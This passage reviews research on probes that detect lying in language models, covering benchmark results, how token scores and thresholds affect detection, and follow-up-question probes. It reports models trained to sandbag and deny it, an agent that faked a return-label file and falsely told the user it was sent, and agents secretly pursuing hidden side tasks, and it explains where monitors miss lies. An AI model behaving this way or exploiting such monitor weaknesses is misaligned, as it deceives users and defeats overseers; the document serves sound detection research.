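Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 to test how well detectors work on different kinds of lie. It covers models that lie because of a prompt and models that researchers have trained to lie. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested several probes on four Liars' Bench subsets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table shows results for a logistic-regression probe that averages activations over the whole answer, at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model.

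| What the model lies about | AUROC | Lies detected | AUROC after training on the same subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example whether it is human | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| The answer to a dangerous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The probes in the last column also read a different place, the model's reply to a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

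An AUROC of 0.13 is worse than guessing but still informative, because reversing every score would raise it to 0.87. In the CCS experiments, researchers used labels to pick the better direction, so this result would have counted as a success. Here the training data fix the direction, so the mistake is visible. The third row shows why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The probe caught 76% of the lies, but it tended to score honest answers higher than lies, so it probably flagged at least as many honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues set the threshold at a probability of 0.5 rather than at a fixed false-alarm rate.

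The third row may also be hard because some answers labelled as lies aren't lies, since the answer key is wrong. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used a model to check the multiple-choice questions behind that subset. It flagged about 30% of them as faulty, mostly because the answer marked correct was wrong. For answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the checking model disagreed with the key on 34% of those labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

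Cooney and colleagues also compared prompted lies with lies that models had learned in training. They trained 13 models to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English, and to deny having them. The median AUROC of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these models. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, which puts the detection rate only four percentage points above the false-alarm rate. The method's scores still tended to be higher for lies than for honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chatbot answers, barely separated the two.

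### How token scores become a verdict

A linear probe can score every token, but a supervisor needs one verdict on the whole answer. Averaging the token scores suits an answer that is deceptive throughout, while taking the highest score suits an otherwise honest answer with one false sentence.

The difference can be large. Suppose honest tokens have independent scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold lets 1% of honest answers trigger an alarm.

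| Deceptive answer | Detected by the average | Detected by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, 10 of them raised by 3 | 42% | 87% |
| 2,000 tokens, 10 of them raised by 3 | 5% | 56% |
| 200 tokens, all raised by 0.2 | 69% | 2% |

In a longer answer, a single lie has less effect on the average score. A longer answer also has more honest tokens that could produce an extreme score, so the threshold for the highest score has to rise. Real token scores are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off. Short true-or-false statements avoid most of this trade-off because they usually contain one claim and have one obvious place to read the score.

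The threshold must also be set on the unit being judged, such as a token or a whole answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the published code set the threshold so that 1% of honest tokens exceeded it, instead of 1% of whole honest answers. After they corrected this, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

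A few short honest answers with high scores could explain why the correction hurt, even though averages vary less than single tokens and should allow a lower threshold. If 97 honest answers have 200 tokens each and three have five tokens each, all with high scores, the three short answers supply less than 0.1% of the tokens, so they barely affect a threshold based on tokens. But they make up 3% of the answers. Cooney and colleagues do not say whether this happened.

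A long task with many steps raises the same question about units. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out everyday tasks with simulated apps, averaging 16 turns, and checks their reports against records of what they did. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable, so it wrote its own file under the same name and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Another agent in the same position admitted the problem but got a lower task-completion score.

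Zhang and colleagues scored each run by its highest token score. This score distinguished the 37 runs with false claims from the 295 without, with an AUROC of 0.979.

| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | Runs with false claims detected |
|---|---|
| 1% | 19% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 57% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

AUROC and the detection rate can differ this much because AUROC averages over all pairs of honest and deceptive items, while a strict threshold depends on the few highest-scoring honest items. Many of the deceptive runs must have scored just below those items. A 1% false alarm rate per turn also means a higher rate per run. If false alarms were independent, about 15% of honest 16-turn runs would contain at least one.

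The researchers replayed the text through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and these probes read that model's activations rather than those of the agents that wrote the reports. The results therefore show that a second model's activations can help identify a false report, but they don't show what the agent that wrote it believed.

### Asking a yes-or-no question afterwards

A supervisor can return to a yes-or-no pair, instead of combining token scores, by adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and applying the probe to the reply. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on models' replies when asked whether they had just lied. On the models trained to lie, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the older probe. A model that read the agents' written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the lies.

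Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report the strongest results for probes, in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 training transcripts of many kinds, half honest and half false. Most of the transcripts themselves show what is true, for instance when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. After each answer or action they insert a question, run the probe once with the reply "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference between the two outputs as the score. Some of their probes also learn how to combine information across tokens and layers.

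Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that saw only the agent's visible actions. The practical difference was much larger. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The false-alarm rate could be higher on new data because the researchers set each threshold on the same honest steps they used for testing.

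The wording of the question still mattered. On BashArena, a set of longer tasks, general questions produced too many false positives, so the researchers instead asked whether the agent had "taken actions towards a hidden side task". A supervisor who did not suspect a hidden task might not think to ask that.

The probes also transferred to eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' collection. AUROC was at least 0.90 on five of the eight. It was lowest, at 0.63, on the model that deliberately failed mathematics questions, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so. Larger and more varied training data probably explain much of the improvement over the earlier probes. Access to activations may explain less, because a simpler method did equally well on these models. It compared how likely the model was to answer "Yes" and "No"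 to the same follow-up question and had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### Deciding whether the model lied

Checking a statement against the facts can show that it is false, but not that the model lied, because lying also depends on what the model believed. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many test labels rest on assumptions about what the model believed. In one test, where a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if it were writing a story. The benchmark's rule labels this answer dishonest, although the model may not have meant to deceive anyone.

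In another example, from an early version of one of the Liars' Bench tests, a user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter, then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter fits the definition of a lie, but the explanation reveals the deception, so someone judging the whole answer could reasonably reach a different verdict from someone judging only the letter.

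Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested open-ended answers to politically sensitive questions, on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. A model from Anthropic scored each answer from 0 (fully truthful) to 100 (maximally deceptive). All the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, but the researchers used only answers that scored below 10 or above 90. This excluded partly true answers, which would not have occurred in a format with two fixed options.
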